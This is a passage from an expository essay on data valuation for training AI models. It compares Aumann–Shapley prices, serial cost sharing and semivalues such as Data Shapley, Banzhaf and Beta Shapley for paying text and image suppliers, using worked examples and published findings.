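As the pieces become smaller, the item-level shares approach the integral. Samet and colleagues picture the goods as several types of corn in one heap, with each grain a player. The grains arrive in random order. When a grain arrives, the grains already there are a random sample of the heap, and a large random sample has nearly the same proportions of each type as the heap. The new grain therefore adds very nearly the derivative of $f$ at some point $tx$ on the diagonal path. The grain is as likely to arrive early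 as late, so every $t$ has equal weight in the integral.

For interchangeable text the two rules agree exactly, whatever the size of the pieces. In the translation example, with one unit of English and three of French, they agree only in the limit:

| Pieces per unit | English share | French share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.479 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.211 |
| 100 | 0.558 | 0.192 |
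| Aumann–Shapley | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |

This works only if all the data comes in small pieces. If the English text stays in one block while the French text is cut into smaller and smaller pieces, the English share approaches 0.538.

The theorem behind the limit covers a broad class of smooth games. As the data is divided more and more finely, the shares approach the same values whichever divisions one chooses, which removes much of the arbitrariness in deciding what counts as an item. The theorem doesn't cover the all-or-nothing translation model, in which one English file earned 0.1 and nine French files together earned 0.9. That model is worth nothing if any part of either text is missing, so its value jumps from 0 to 1 when the last piece arrives, however finely the files are divided. Researchers who explain the predictions of machine-learning models also use the theorem. *OperatorSHAP*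 (2026) relies on it for neural operators, which are networks that take whole functions as inputs, and *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) treats a continuous interval of variables as the players.

With enough owners, Shapley shares computed for whole owners can approximate those computed for grains of data. The Shapley value in effect averages an owner's marginal contribution over groups drawn by picking a size at random and then a random group of that size. Garrido-Lucero, Heymann and colleagues (2023) prove in *DU-Shapley* that the share of the data held by such a group approaches a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 as the number of owners grows. If the value depends smoothly on the total amount of data, each owner's share per unit of data then comes close to the average value per unit. The approximation is poor when some owners hold far more than others,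 as C does in the running example.

The same researchers reject valuing a dataset by adding up the values of its items. In their example, a model is worth 1 if it has seen both of two records and 0 otherwise. One owner holds the first record, a second holds the second, and a third holds two copies of the second. Dividing the value among owners gives them 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Dividing it among items gives them 3/4, 1/12 and 1/6, so the third owner earns twice as much as the second for the same information. This is a fair objection to counting records. It has less force against a price per unit if quantity is measured in a way that ignores repeats, though that is difficult to do.

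### Kinks, jumps and the first page

The uniqueness theorem assumes that $f(0) = 0$ and that the slopes of $f$ change continuously at all quantities, including zero. The running example breaks the second assumption, since the slope of $\sqrt{n}$ is infinite at $n = 0$. The integral is still finite, though, and consistency and cost sharing alone determine the price for any function of the total, smooth or not.

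Kinks that the diagonal path only crosses also cause no problem. The marginal costs in the transport example jump halfway along the path, and Samet and colleagues proved that the axioms still determine a single rule for a class of functions that includes this example. A problem arises when the whole path lies on a kink, as in their example of $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at one unit of each. For data, this describes two suppliers who hold the same book and each hand over some number of pages from the beginning. If both supply the same number, one more page from either raises the value, but one page fewer from either leaves it unchanged, so the partial derivatives don't exist.

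Haimanko extends the rule to such cases by taking a tiny random step off the diagonal, measuring the slope there and averaging over all the steps. The steps follow the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, so that splitting one kind of data into two identical kinds leaves the price unchanged. In the book example, each supplier is ahead in half the steps and earns half the value. Haimanko proves that no other rule satisfies the five axioms for two classes of cost function, those made of flat pieces and certain convex ones. Convex costs correspond to increasing returns, so the flat-piece result is probably more useful for data.

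The extension still allows sudden changes in the suppliers' shares near a kink. Suppose a translation model earns 1 per unit of matched text, so that $f(x, y) = \min(x, y)$ for $x$ units of English text and $y$ units of French. With one unit of each, the suppliers get 0.5 each. If the French supplier then delivers 1.01 units, there is less English than French text all along the diagonal path, so the English supplier gets the whole value and the French supplier gets nothing, although the model still earns 1. The owner-level Shapley value gives each supplier 0.5 in both cases.

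For other value functions, the formula breaks down at the start of the path. Suppose a model's worth depends only on the fraction of good text in its training data, $x/(x+y)$, where $x$ is good text and $y$ is bad. With one unit of each, the slope for good text at the point $t$ is $1/(4t)$, and its average over the path is infinite. The good supplier would receive an infinite payment, and the bad supplier would face an infinite charge. Tamine and colleagues study value functions of this type, which depend on the mix of data and not on the amount. The sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(I-1)$ in their result is the finite counterpart of this integral. It is finite because each owner is a player of fixed size, so the path never gets closer to zero than one owner's data.

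Tamine and colleagues also caution that assuming a smooth value function excludes many that arise in practice, especially those defined by complex training procedures. The Aumann–Shapley theorem has the same limitation. Treating text as continuous introduces little error because a single page is tiny compared with a large model's training set, but the trained model's value is not guaranteed to vary smoothly with the mix of data.

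The condition $f(0) = 0$ fails when a developer improves an existing model that already has positive value. The formula then divides only the gain, $f(x) - f(0)$. A fixed cost, incurred in full with the first page, is harder to allocate because later pages cause none of it. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* alters the axioms slightly to spread such a cost over the prices. A developer can avoid the problem by deducting the cost of computers and engineers before dividing the value.

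### Whether to shrink everyone at once

The diagonal path compares the real dataset with smaller versions of itself. One reason to accept this comparison is that a random sample of the pooled data is such a version, so nobody has to judge whose data comes first. Another is that a contributor's total doesn't depend on how finely the developer sorts the data into kinds. If C's archive is five parts news and two parts recipes, every dataset on the path keeps that mix, so C's total is the same whether the developer prices the archive as one kind of data or two.

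When a publisher refuses a licence, the developer loses that publisher's whole archive and keeps everyone else's. But every nonempty dataset on the diagonal path contains some of each contributor's data, so the prices don't show what the model would be worth without A, or what A's text would be worth alone. Two value functions with the same values and slopes along the path give the same prices, even if A is indispensable in one and replaceable in the other.

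A developer with a smaller budget would not keep the same mix either. If the full dataset has one unit of English and three of French, the halfway point on the path has half a unit of English and one and a half of French, and is worth 0.375. A developer choosing two units from the same supply would take one of each and get a value of 0.5. Every dataset on the path has three times as much French as English, so the French supplier's price reflects everyone's purchasing decisions as well as the usefulness of French.

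The equal weighting of all sizes is also open to question. In the running example, a model reaches half its final value with a quarter of the text, so half of the money rewards improvements to models that nobody would have sold. This affects the split whenever some data is useful only at scale. Suppose general text $x$ and specialist text $y$ give a value of $x + x^2 y$, with one unit of each, for a total of 2. Removing the specialist text would lower the value by 1, but its Aumann–Shapley share is only 0.333, because it adds value at a rate of 1 to the full model but 0.25 to a model half the size. The supplier of general text gets 1.667 and can argue that the specialist text would have been worthless without the general text. Counting the larger models more heavily requires giving up one of the five axioms, and if the first four are kept, the shares no longer add up to the value.

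## Serial cost sharing and the axioms that cannot hold together

On the diagonal path, C supplies seven-tenths of every smaller model because it supplies seven-tenths of the full one. Serial cost sharing instead measures contributions along a path where every contributor adds text at the same speed until its text runs out. A model trained on three units therefore has one unit each from A, B and C, although C holds seven times as much text as A.

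*Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) proposed the rule for a fixed group of agents who share the cost of a single product with rising unit costs. To apply its formula to value, suppose all the data is interchangeable and a model trained on $T$ units is worth $h(T)$. Contributor $i$ supplies $x_i$ units, and the $n$ contributors are numbered from smallest to largest supply, so that $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_n$.

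1. The smallest contributor gets $1/n$ of the value of a model trained on $n x_1$ units, the amount there would be if everyone supplied as little as the smallest.
2. The second smallest gets the same payment, plus $1/(n-1)$ of the value added when the total grows from $n x_1$ to $x_1 + (n-1)x_2$ units.
3. The third smallest gets what the second gets, plus $1/(n-2)$ of the value added when the total grows to $x_1 + x_2 + (n-2)x_3$ units.

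The steps continue until the largest contributor alone receives the last increase. With $s_k = x_1 + \dots + x_{k-1} + (n-k+1)x_k$ and $s_0 = 0$, the share of contributor $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{h(s_k) - h(s_{k-1})}{n-k+1}.$$

In the running example the totals $s_k$ are 3, 5 and 10 units. A gets $\sqrt{3}/3 = 0.577$. B gets that plus half of $\sqrt{5} - \sqrt{3}$, for a total of 0.829. C gets what B gets plus all of $\sqrt{10} - \sqrt{5}$, for a total of 1.756. The three shares sum to 3.162.

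Budget balance and two other conditions uniquely determine this rule, as Téjédo and Truchon (2001) explain in *Serial Cost Sharing in Multidimensional Contexts*. *Equal treatment of equals* gives the same share to contributors who supply the same amount. *Independence of larger demands* means a contributor's share does not depend on how much the larger contributors supply. By the second condition, A earns the same as if B and C supplied one unit each, and by the first, that is a third of $\sqrt{3}$, or 0.577. B earns the same as if C supplied two units. The model would then be worth $\sqrt{5} = 2.236$, and B and C would split equally what remains after A's 0.577. C gets the rest of the full value.

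### The three rules on the same text

| | A (1 unit) | B (2 units) | C (7 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial rule | 0.577 | 0.829 | 1.756 |
| Owner-level Shapley value | 0.471 | 0.764 | 1.928 |
| Aumann–Shapley prices | 0.316 | 0.632 | 2.214 |

The serial rule pays A 0.577 per unit, B 0.415 and C 0.251, a wider spread than under the owner-level Shapley value.

Moulin's survey explains the differences through *rationing*, the division of a limited amount among people whose claims exceed it. Suppose the developer can use only three of the ten units. It could take them in proportion to each contributor's supply, put the contributors in a random queue and take all it can from each in turn until it has three, or take equal amounts from each. Aumann–Shapley prices correspond to proportional rationing, the Shapley value to the random queue, and the serial rule to equal amounts. The entries in the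 next table are in units of text, averaged over the six orders for the queue.

| Way of choosing 3 units out of 10 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Random queue | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Equal amounts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As the model grows from nothing to full size, contributors split the value of each addition of text in proportion to how much of it they supply. With diminishing returns, the first units add the most value and the last add the least. Under the serial rule, A's whole supply falls within the first three units, and C alone supplies the last five.

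With increasing returns the order reverses. If a model trained on $T$ units is worth $T^2$, the full model is worth 100. The serial rule gives A 3, B 11 and C 86, while the other two rules both give 10, 20 and 70. The serial rule gives A less because it counts A's text among the first units, which add the least value.

The order of the additions also protects small contributors from large ones. If C's archive grows from 7 to 70 units, A's serial share stays at 0.577, while its Shapley share falls to 0.416 and its Aumann–Shapley share to 0.117. With diminishing returns, every contributor's serial share is at least $h(n x_i)/n$, the share it would get if everyone else supplied as much as it does. This holds because the model has at most $nz$ units when each contributor has added up to $z$, so one more unit adds at least as much value as it would in a pool of equal suppliers. C's minimum is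 $\sqrt{21}/3 = 1.528$. Aumann–Shapley prices give A and B less than their corresponding minimums.

C could object that its first unit is as good as A's and that its other six deserve more than what is left over. The objection is stronger when a model needs a minimum amount of text. Suppose a model is worth 1 if it has at least four units and nothing otherwise. C can supply four units alone, but A and B together cannot. The owner-level Shapley value therefore gives C everything. The serial rule gives B and C a half each, because the owners add text in equal amounts and the model reaches four units while B and C are both still contributing. Under the serial rule, A would get nothing with 1.33 units of text and a third with 1.34.

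Hougaard and Østerdal (2007), in *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing*, study de Frutos's 1998 variant, which starts from the largest contributor. C, the largest here, would get a third of the value of a 21-unit model. The smaller contributors' shares follow by subtraction, giving A 0.740, B 0.895 and C 1.528. To use this rule for data, the developer would need to know the value of a model trained on more than twice the text that exists.

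### How much text each contributor would supply

So far the quantities have been fixed. Moulin and Shenker also asked what happens when people choose their own quantities, knowing how the rule will divide the cost. To illustrate their answer with the running example, suppose producing a unit of text costs A 0.289, B 0.224 and C 0.158, and each contributor wants the largest possible profit, its share minus its costs.

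Under the serial rule, a contributor's next unit earns the slope of $h$ at the total reached so far. That total is at most three times what the contributor has supplied. Whatever the others do, B's next unit therefore earns more than its cost of 0.224 until B has supplied at least 5/3 units, and C's next unit earns more than its cost of 0.158 until C has supplied at least 10/3, so supplying less is a mistake. Once A can rule out such mistakes, it knows that both others will supply more than it wants to. Its share from $z$ units is then $\sqrt{3z}/3$, and its profit is highest at exactly one unit. B, knowing this, does best with two units, and C does best with seven. These are the quantities in the running example.

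Game theorists call a game *dominance solvable* if repeatedly deleting choices that are worse than another choice, whatever the other players do, leaves a single outcome. Moulin and Shenker proved that the serial rule produces such a game when unit costs rise and the agents have convex and monotonic preferences. For data, this means that returns diminish, and that contributors want more money and find each extra unit at least as hard to supply as the last. Moulin and Shenker also proved that no group of agents can all benefit by changing their quantities together from that outcome, and that no other smooth rule has exactly one *Nash equilibrium* (a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone) for every set of preferences.

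If each supplier in the example is instead paid the average value per unit, A withdraws, B supplies 3.7 units and C supplies 11.7. The model is larger than under the serial rule, but total profit, meaning total value minus the cost of producing the text, is 1.243 instead of 1.320. Suppliers provide too much text because the average they receive includes the high value of early text. The serial outcome isn't the best possible either, since total profit would be 1.581 if C wrote all ten units.

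C's lower cost also gives the contributors a reason to trade outside the rule. C could write A's unit for 0.158, and the two could divide the 0.131 saved. The rule therefore resists group deviations only if contributors cannot pass text or money to one another, which a developer can rarely verify. A contributor could also split an archive among several accounts to exploit the higher pay for small quantities.

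The conditions on preferences also exclude some common cases. A publisher that must scan its archive before licensing any of it has a large cost for the first page and almost none afterwards, so the results do not guarantee a single outcome. They do not cover a model that is worth little until it reaches a certain size, either.

Ruling out bad choices step by step requires people to reason about one another's costs, which they may not know. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Serial Cost Sharing Rule* compared laboratory subjects' choices and payoffs with the best attainable allocation. After some learning, the subjects reached almost efficient allocations.

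The serial rule is a limiting case of a larger family of rules with similar protection against manipulation by groups. According to *Incremental cost sharing* (1999), when unit costs rise and each agent's demand makes serving the others more expensive, the rules with this protection hand out one unit at a time in a sequence fixed in advance and charge the marginal cost of each. In the running example, if A, B and C take turns adding one unit until their text runs out, they earn 1.000, 0.682 and 1.480. A gains from going first, but if they take turns with hundredths of a unit, A earns about 0.63, and its earnings approach 0.577 as the pieces shrink.

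### Paths through different kinds of data

None of this applies directly to photographs and captions, because the rule adds up quantities. Friedman and Moulin's extension keeps the idea of equal speed and drops the sum. At time $t$, contributor $i$ has added $\min(t, x_i)$ units of its own kind of data, and it earns the marginal contributions of those units:

$$\varphi_i(f, x) = \int_0^{x_i} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\min(t, x_1), \dots, \min(t, x_n)\bigr)\, dt.$$

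If all the data is interchangeable, this formula gives the same shares as the steps above.

Each of the three rules follows one or more paths of growing datasets, from nothing to the full dataset, and credits each increase in value to the contributor whose data caused it. Aumann–Shapley prices follow the diagonal. The owner-level Shapley value averages over paths that add one contributor's whole dataset at a time. The serial path adds equal amounts of data from each contributor and changes direction whenever one of them runs out.

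Every path rule satisfies budget balance. It also satisfies the dummy axiom, because useless data causes no increase, and additivity, because the increase in a sum of two functions is the sum of their increases. It is harder to prove that only averages of path rules satisfy these conditions. Moulin and Vohra prove this for data in whole units, and their result about averages over orders is a special case. Their proof represents datasets as points on a grid, joined by steps that add one unit each. An additive rule corresponds to one unit of flow through this network from the empty dataset to the full one, and any such flow is a mixture of paths. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, quote the corresponding theorem for continuous quantities.

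Choosing an additive rule that satisfies the dummy axiom therefore means choosing paths, and the choice can greatly change each supplier's share. Suppose a model is worth $xy$, where one supplier provides $x = 3$ units of data and another provides $y = 1$. Aumann–Shapley prices and the owner-level Shapley value both divide the total of 3 equally. The serial rule increases both suppliers' data at the same rate until each has added one unit, which earns them 0.5 each. The supplier of $x$ then earns 2 for adding the other two units, so the final shares are 2.5 for $x$ and 0.5 for $y$.

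The other two rules agree here because of the form of the value function. Sun and Sundararajan prove that they agree at all quantities if and only if the value function is the sum of two parts, one that may contain products of different variables but no powers of a single variable, and one that is a sum of separate functions of each variable. The two rules therefore still agree when one kind of data has diminishing returns that don't depend on the other kinds. They can disagree when those diminishing returns depend on the amounts of the other kinds, as they do when different suppliers' text is interchangeable.

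### The Friedman–Moulin theorem

Friedman and Moulin showed in 1999 that the three rules come from three different pairs of axioms. They considered rules that satisfy additivity and the dummy axiom, and tested them against four other conditions.

*Scale invariance*, as before, means that a change of units does not change the shares.

*Demand monotonicity*, also as before, means that nobody earns less by supplying more. It applies to value functions that never fall as data grows.

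*Average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods* means that interchangeable data earns the average value per unit, as it does under Aumann–Shapley prices.

The *upper bound for homogeneous goods*, which also concerns interchangeable data, limits contributor $i$'s share to $h(n x_i)$, the value of a model trained on $n$ datasets the size of $i$'s. In cost sharing, this limit protects someone who makes a few calls from paying for expensive equipment that the network would not need if everyone called as little. When value is being divided, it instead limits what a small contributor may receive.

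The limit matters for a model that is worth nothing until it has four units of text and gains 1 for every unit beyond that. The running example's ten units are then worth 6. Three contributors of A's size would have only three units, so A's limit is zero. The serial rule respects this limit by giving A nothing, but Aumann–Shapley prices give A 0.6 and the owner-level Shapley value gives it 0.5. With diminishing returns, all three rules respect the limit. But an axiom must hold for every value function, so a condition that matters only for models with a minimum size still helps determine the shares for all other models.

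Among additive rules that satisfy the dummy axiom:

- scale invariance and demand monotonicity together give the random-order values, which average over orders of arrival with any probabilities and include the owner-level Shapley value;
- demand monotonicity and the upper bound together give the serial rule;
- scale invariance and average-cost pricing together give Aumann–Shapley prices.

No rule satisfies any other combination of the four.

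| | Random-order values | Serial rule | Aumann–Shapley prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | yes | no | yes |
| Demand monotonicity | yes | yes | no |
| Upper bound | no | yes | no |
| Average-cost pricing | no | no | yes |

The upper bound contradicts average-cost pricing because, in the model with the four-unit minimum, A would have to receive both 0 and 0.6. Showing that scale invariance conflicts with the serial rule takes a little algebra.

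No rule can give the serial shares whenever data is interchangeable and also satisfy additivity, the dummy axiom and scale invariance. Take one unit each of $x$ and $y$. For the value function $(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$, the total is 4 and the supplier of $x$ gets 2. By the dummy axiom, it gets all of $x^2$, which is 1, and none of $y^2$. By additivity, it gets the remaining 1 from $2xy$, or 0.5 from each $xy$. For $(x+2y)^2 = x^2 + 4xy + 4y^2$, scale invariance means that counting $y$ in half-units doesn't change the shares. The two kinds are then interchangeable, with quantities of 1 and 2. As the smaller contributor, the supplier of $x$ gets half of $(1+1)^2$, which is 2. Subtracting 1 for $x^2$ leaves 1 from $4xy$, or 0.25 from each $xy$. The rule would therefore have to give the supplier of $x$ both 0.5 and 0.25 for $xy$ at the same quantities. Téjédo and Truchon credit the general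 result, that no additive extension of the serial rule to several goods is scale invariant, to Kolpin in 1996.

### Earning less by supplying more

The translation model from the last section is worth $f(x, y) = xy/(x+y)$ for $x$ units of English text and $y$ of French. With one unit of each, all three rules pay each supplier 0.25. If the English supplier then delivers three units while the French supplier still delivers one, the model's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

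| English supplier's pay | 1 English, 1 French | 3 English, 1 French | Same data, English in half-units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley prices | 0.250 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Serial rule | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.639 |
| Owner-level Shapley value | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Under Aumann–Shapley prices, the English supplier loses a quarter of its pay by tripling its contribution, just as the French supplier did when French was the plentiful language. A supplier that holds three units would earn the most by delivering only one, leaving the developer with a model worth 0.5 instead of 0.75.

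A more extreme case shows why scale invariance and demand monotonicity leave only rules based on orders of arrival. Suppose a model is worth 1 if it has at least one unit of text and one unit of labels, and 0 otherwise. One supplier delivers one unit of text and another delivers two units of labels. On the diagonal path, the labels reach one unit halfway along and the text reaches one unit only at the end, so the text completes the requirement and earns 1. If the text supplier delivers three units instead, the text reaches one unit a third of the way along, the labels complete the requirement, and the text supplier earns nothing. Delivering more text has lowered the supplier's payment, which violates demand monotonicity. Scale invariance requires a path to keep the same shape in percentages of each supply, so this reversal is possible on any single path unless it adds all of one kind before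 any of the other.

The serial rule avoids the problem because a contributor's additional units come after its earlier ones and do not change what the earlier ones earned. In the formula, raising $x_i$ leaves the integrand unchanged up to the old $x_i$ and adds an interval on which the marginal contribution is never negative. In the translation example, the first English unit still earns 0.25, and the next two together add another 0.25 to the model's value while the French supply stays at one unit.

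Moulin and Sprumont (2003) propose extending this protection to groups through *group monotonicity*, which in terms of value requires that if several contributors supply more, they do not all earn less. Consider a model that is worth 1 if it has an image archive and at least two units of text. Two text suppliers with one unit each are both indispensable, as is the archive, so the owner-level Shapley value gives everyone a third. If both text suppliers double their supply, either of them is enough, so the archive's share rises to two-thirds and each text supplier's share falls to a sixth. Both suppliers earn less after supplying more, although neither would have lost anything by expanding alone.

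The serial rule is group monotonic. When a group increases its supply, the path stays the same until the original supply of the member that had supplied the least runs out, so that member earns at least as much as before. Moulin and Sprumont show that neither Aumann–Shapley prices nor the Shapley–Shubik method is group monotonic. *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2010) derives the serial rule with group monotonicity as the main axiom.

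Cost-sharing rules can reward the quantity of data more easily than its quality. Friedman (2004) considers three further axioms for sharing a surplus: workers gain when they become more productive, productive workers receive some pay, and shares are well defined and continuous when output depends on reaching a threshold. None of the standard equitable rules satisfies any of them. One reason is that a path rule measures marginal contributions only at the datasets on its paths, so a contributor whose data becomes more useful in every mix off those paths earns nothing extra. Friedman constructs alternatives, including a "Spread Serial" mechanism.

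### Choosing the unit

The last column of the table uses the same data as the middle one, but the developer now counts English in half-units, so there are six half-units of English and one unit of French. On the serial path, English and French still grow at equal speed by count, so only one half-unit of English has been added when the French text runs out. English text earns 0.222 up to that point. The other five half-units then earn the rest of the increase, $0.750 - 0.333 = 0.417$, bringing the total for English to 0.639.

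If the developer multiplies the count of English text by $a$, with $a \ge 1/3$, the English supplier's serial share is

$$0.75 - \frac{1}{(1+a)^2}.$$

Counting in tenths of a unit gives the English supplier 0.742, almost the whole value of 0.75. Counting in units ten times as large gives it 0.025. Whoever chooses the unit can produce any split between these two, or any split closer to all or nothing.

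Measuring each kind of data relative to the amount supplied, so that every contributor supplies exactly one unit, does not solve the problem. All the contributors' data is then used up at the same moment, so the serial path becomes the diagonal and the shares are the Aumann–Shapley shares. The English supplier gets 0.1875 for three units, and supplying more once again lowers its pay.

A second remedy gives up additivity. *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (Koster, 1998) studies the Moulin–Shenker rule for different goods. This rule changes the speeds so that every contributor who still has data to add earns money at the same rate. If a photograph always adds twice as much value as a caption, captions join twice as fast. Units no longer matter, because the rule compares contributions by value, and supplying more still never lowers anyone's pay. Koster proves that, under mild regularity conditions,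 this is the only rule that combines scale invariance with *self-consistency*, which allows people to divide part of the value when all their shares are equal and then treat the remainder as a new problem.

The drawback of this remedy is that the path depends on the value function, so merging the accounts for subscriptions and licences can change the shares. Koster also assumes that every kind of data always adds value at a rate above some positive minimum. The translation model breaks this assumption, since English text adds nothing until there is some French. Téjédo and Truchon describe another non-additive version, Sprumont's Axial Serial Rule, which compares contributors by their stand-alone values. It has the same problem with labels, which are worth nothing without something to label.

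### Text, images and labels

For a developer that buys text, images and labels, dependence on the unit is the worse of the two failures. Images can be counted in files, pixels or hours of a photographer's work, and labels can be counted individually or by labelled image. Developers often convert text and images into tokens, the small pieces of data that a model processes, but this doesn't solve the problem because the number of tokens per image is a design choice. Under a serial rule based on tokens, an engineering decision could move money between photographers and writers. Sun and Sundararajan call scale invariance especially compelling when the variables are quantities of entirely different things.

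The monotonicity failure of Aumann–Shapley prices matters less when no supplier is very large. In the translation model, suppose many firms supply English text and one of them holds $x_i$ of the $X$ units. It earns $x_i\, y^2/(X+y)^2$, which rises with $x_i$ as long as the firm holds less than half of the model's combined English and French text. The supplier that lost money by tripling its contribution then held three of the four units. A developer can watch for a supplier of that size and negotiate a fixed quantity with it, but has no neutral way to choose between pixels and files as the unit of data.

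The threshold for withholding depends on the value function, though, and the all-or-nothing example shows that the loss can be total. A developer worried about withheld archives could use the owner-level Shapley value, which avoids both failures. Under that rule, however, groups of suppliers can lose by expanding together, and interchangeable text earns more per unit in small archives than in large ones.

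If all the contributors supply text of similar quality in one language, their contributions have a natural common unit, and the main objection to the serial rule no longer applies. The remaining dispute is over how much to favour small suppliers. In the running example, C would earn 0.458 more under Aumann–Shapley prices than under the serial rule, and A and B together would earn 0.458 less.

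## Scores that do not add up to the total

The rules compared so far give A, B and C different shares, but the shares always add up to 3.162. Many of the scores that machine-learning researchers use to value data keep the Shapley value's other axioms but drop budget balance, so the contributors' scores can add up to more or less than the model is worth.

### Semivalues

Economists call these scores *semivalues*. Dubey, Neyman and Weber worked out their general form in 1981, and Tian, Sim and colleagues (2023), in *DeRDaVa*, apply it to suppliers of training data. Let $\Delta_i(s)$ be contributor $i$'s average marginal contribution to groups of $s$ other contributors. A semivalue is a weighted average of these numbers over all group sizes:

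$$\varphi_i(v) = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} w_s\,\Delta_i(s), \qquad w_s \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} w_s = 1.$$

A score has this form if and only if it satisfies additivity, symmetry, the requirement that no score is negative when adding data never lowers the value, and a stronger version of the dummy axiom. The stronger version requires that a contributor whose data adds the same amount $c$ to every group scores exactly $c$. This fixes the scale of the scores, whereas under the weaker version twice the Shapley value would also qualify.

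The Shapley value gives every group size the same weight, $1/n$. The leave-one-out value puts all the weight on the group that contains everyone else. *Data Banzhaf*, which adapts John Banzhaf's 1960s index of power in weighted voting, weights every group equally, so medium sizes get the most total weight because they have the most groups. *Beta Shapley* is a family of scores with two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Raising $\alpha$ moves weight towards small groups, and raising $\beta$ moves it towards large ones. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value.

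In the running example, with each contributor's whole dataset as one player, the scores are as follows.

| | Weights on groups of 0, 1 and 2 others | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0.162 | 0.334 | 1.430 | 1.926 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.250, 0.500, 0.250 | 0.416 | 0.709 | 1.873 | 2.997 |
| Shapley value | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.471 | 0.764 | 1.928 | 3.162 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.889, 0.105, 0.007 | 0.916 | 1.316 | 2.540 | 4.772 |

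Beta(16,1) scores depend mostly on what each contributor's text is worth alone, so a developer who paid each contributor their score would owe 4.772 in total for a model worth 3.162.

### Ranking and cleaning data

A developer who needs only a ranking does not need budget balance, the requirement that scores add up to the total. Kwon and Zou (2021) dropped it for this reason in *Beta Shapley*, since multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the order unchanged. They also proved that two semivalues are identical if their scores always have the same total. The Shapley value always balances the budget, so the scores from any other semivalue must fail to add up to the total for some value function.

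Kwon and Zou preferred another semivalue for a statistical reason. One more example hardly changes a model that already has plenty of data, so its marginal contribution to a large dataset is small compared with the random variation. They flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the examples in datasets of 200 and compared the marginal contributions of correct and mislabelled examples. The gap between the two was clear in small subsets but disappeared in subsets of more than about 150. The Shapley value gives those uninformative large subsets as much weight as the small ones.

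They then used the scores to find flipped labels in 15 datasets with logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.458 for Beta(16,1), 0.411 for Data Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out. They also trained models on a quarter of the data, favouring high-scoring examples. Accuracy averaged 75.7 per cent with Beta(16,1), 74.9 per cent with Data Shapley, 72.2 per cent with a random quarter and 56.4 per cent with leave-one-out. Data Shapley did slightly better than the others at removing the worst examples from the full dataset.

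Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, studied a different source of noise. Neural networks learn from randomly ordered batches of data, so training twice on the same dataset gives models with different test scores. They valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. They compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for Data Banzhaf.

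They explain the difference by a *safety margin*. Suppose one item is better than another by at least $\tau$, on average, at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the measured model scores that could reverse the order of two such items. For $n$ items, it is $\tau$ for leave-one-out and $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$ for Data Banzhaf, the largest margin of any semivalue. For ten items, their formulas give $\tau$ for leave-one-out, $5.8\tau$ for the Shapley value and $16\tau$ for Data Banzhaf. Uneven weights make a score less robust because errors in heavily weighted subsets change it more, whereas Data Banzhaf weights all subsets equally.

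The guarantee covers the worst possible errors, including deliberate ones, but ordinary training noise may be less harmful. Li and Yu's *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* addresses the same noise with a broader family of values, in which each of the other items joins the subset with a fixed probability that need not be one half. A developer can also average the test scores of several training runs, but this multiplies the computation required.

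Wang and Jia's tests of label cleaning, which used neural networks instead of logistic regression, did not confirm the earlier ranking of methods. Data Banzhaf had the best F1 score on six of 13 datasets, Data Shapley on three, Beta(4,1) on three, leave-one-out on one and Beta(16,1) on none. Over the nine datasets for which Wang and Jia report both, Data Shapley averages 0.443 and Beta(16,1) averages 0.376, whereas Kwon and Zou found the opposite order. The two tests also used different rules for flagging low scores as errors, so the best weighting seems to depend on the model and the procedure as much as on the data.

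As with Data Shapley, success at finding bad examples doesn't show that the scores would be fair as payments, a use that Tian and colleagues, among others, have in mind for semivalues. Noise still matters for payments, because if the ranking changes from one training run to the next, the payments change too.

### One path, different weights

The derivation of Aumann–Shapley prices shows how these scores are related. Without the cost-sharing axiom, the other four axioms allow any weighting of the diagonal path. Samet and Tauman call this result Theorem A and write the prices as

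$$P_i(f, x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx)\, d\mu(t),$$

where the measure $\mu$ gives a nonnegative weight to each part of the path. Samet and Tauman note that their theorem parallels a result about semivalues in games with a continuum of players.

The scores used in machine learning fit the same formula. The following argument is derived from published results but is not itself a published theorem.

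1. Kwon and Zou show that any probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 defines a semivalue. In effect, the method draws a number $t$ from the distribution, lets each of the other items join with probability $t$, and records the marginal contribution of the item in question.
2. Leave-one-out always uses $t = 1$, so every other item joins. Data Banzhaf always uses $t = 1/2$, which makes every subset equally likely. For the Shapley value, $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For Beta Shapley, its density is proportional to $t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}$, the beta curve that gives the method its name.
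3. If the data consists of many small items and the value function is smooth, the earlier argument about grains of corn applies, and another item adds value at nearly the rate $\partial f/\partial x_i(tx)$. Averaging over $t$ gives the formula in Theorem A, with the distribution of $t$ as the measure $\mu$.

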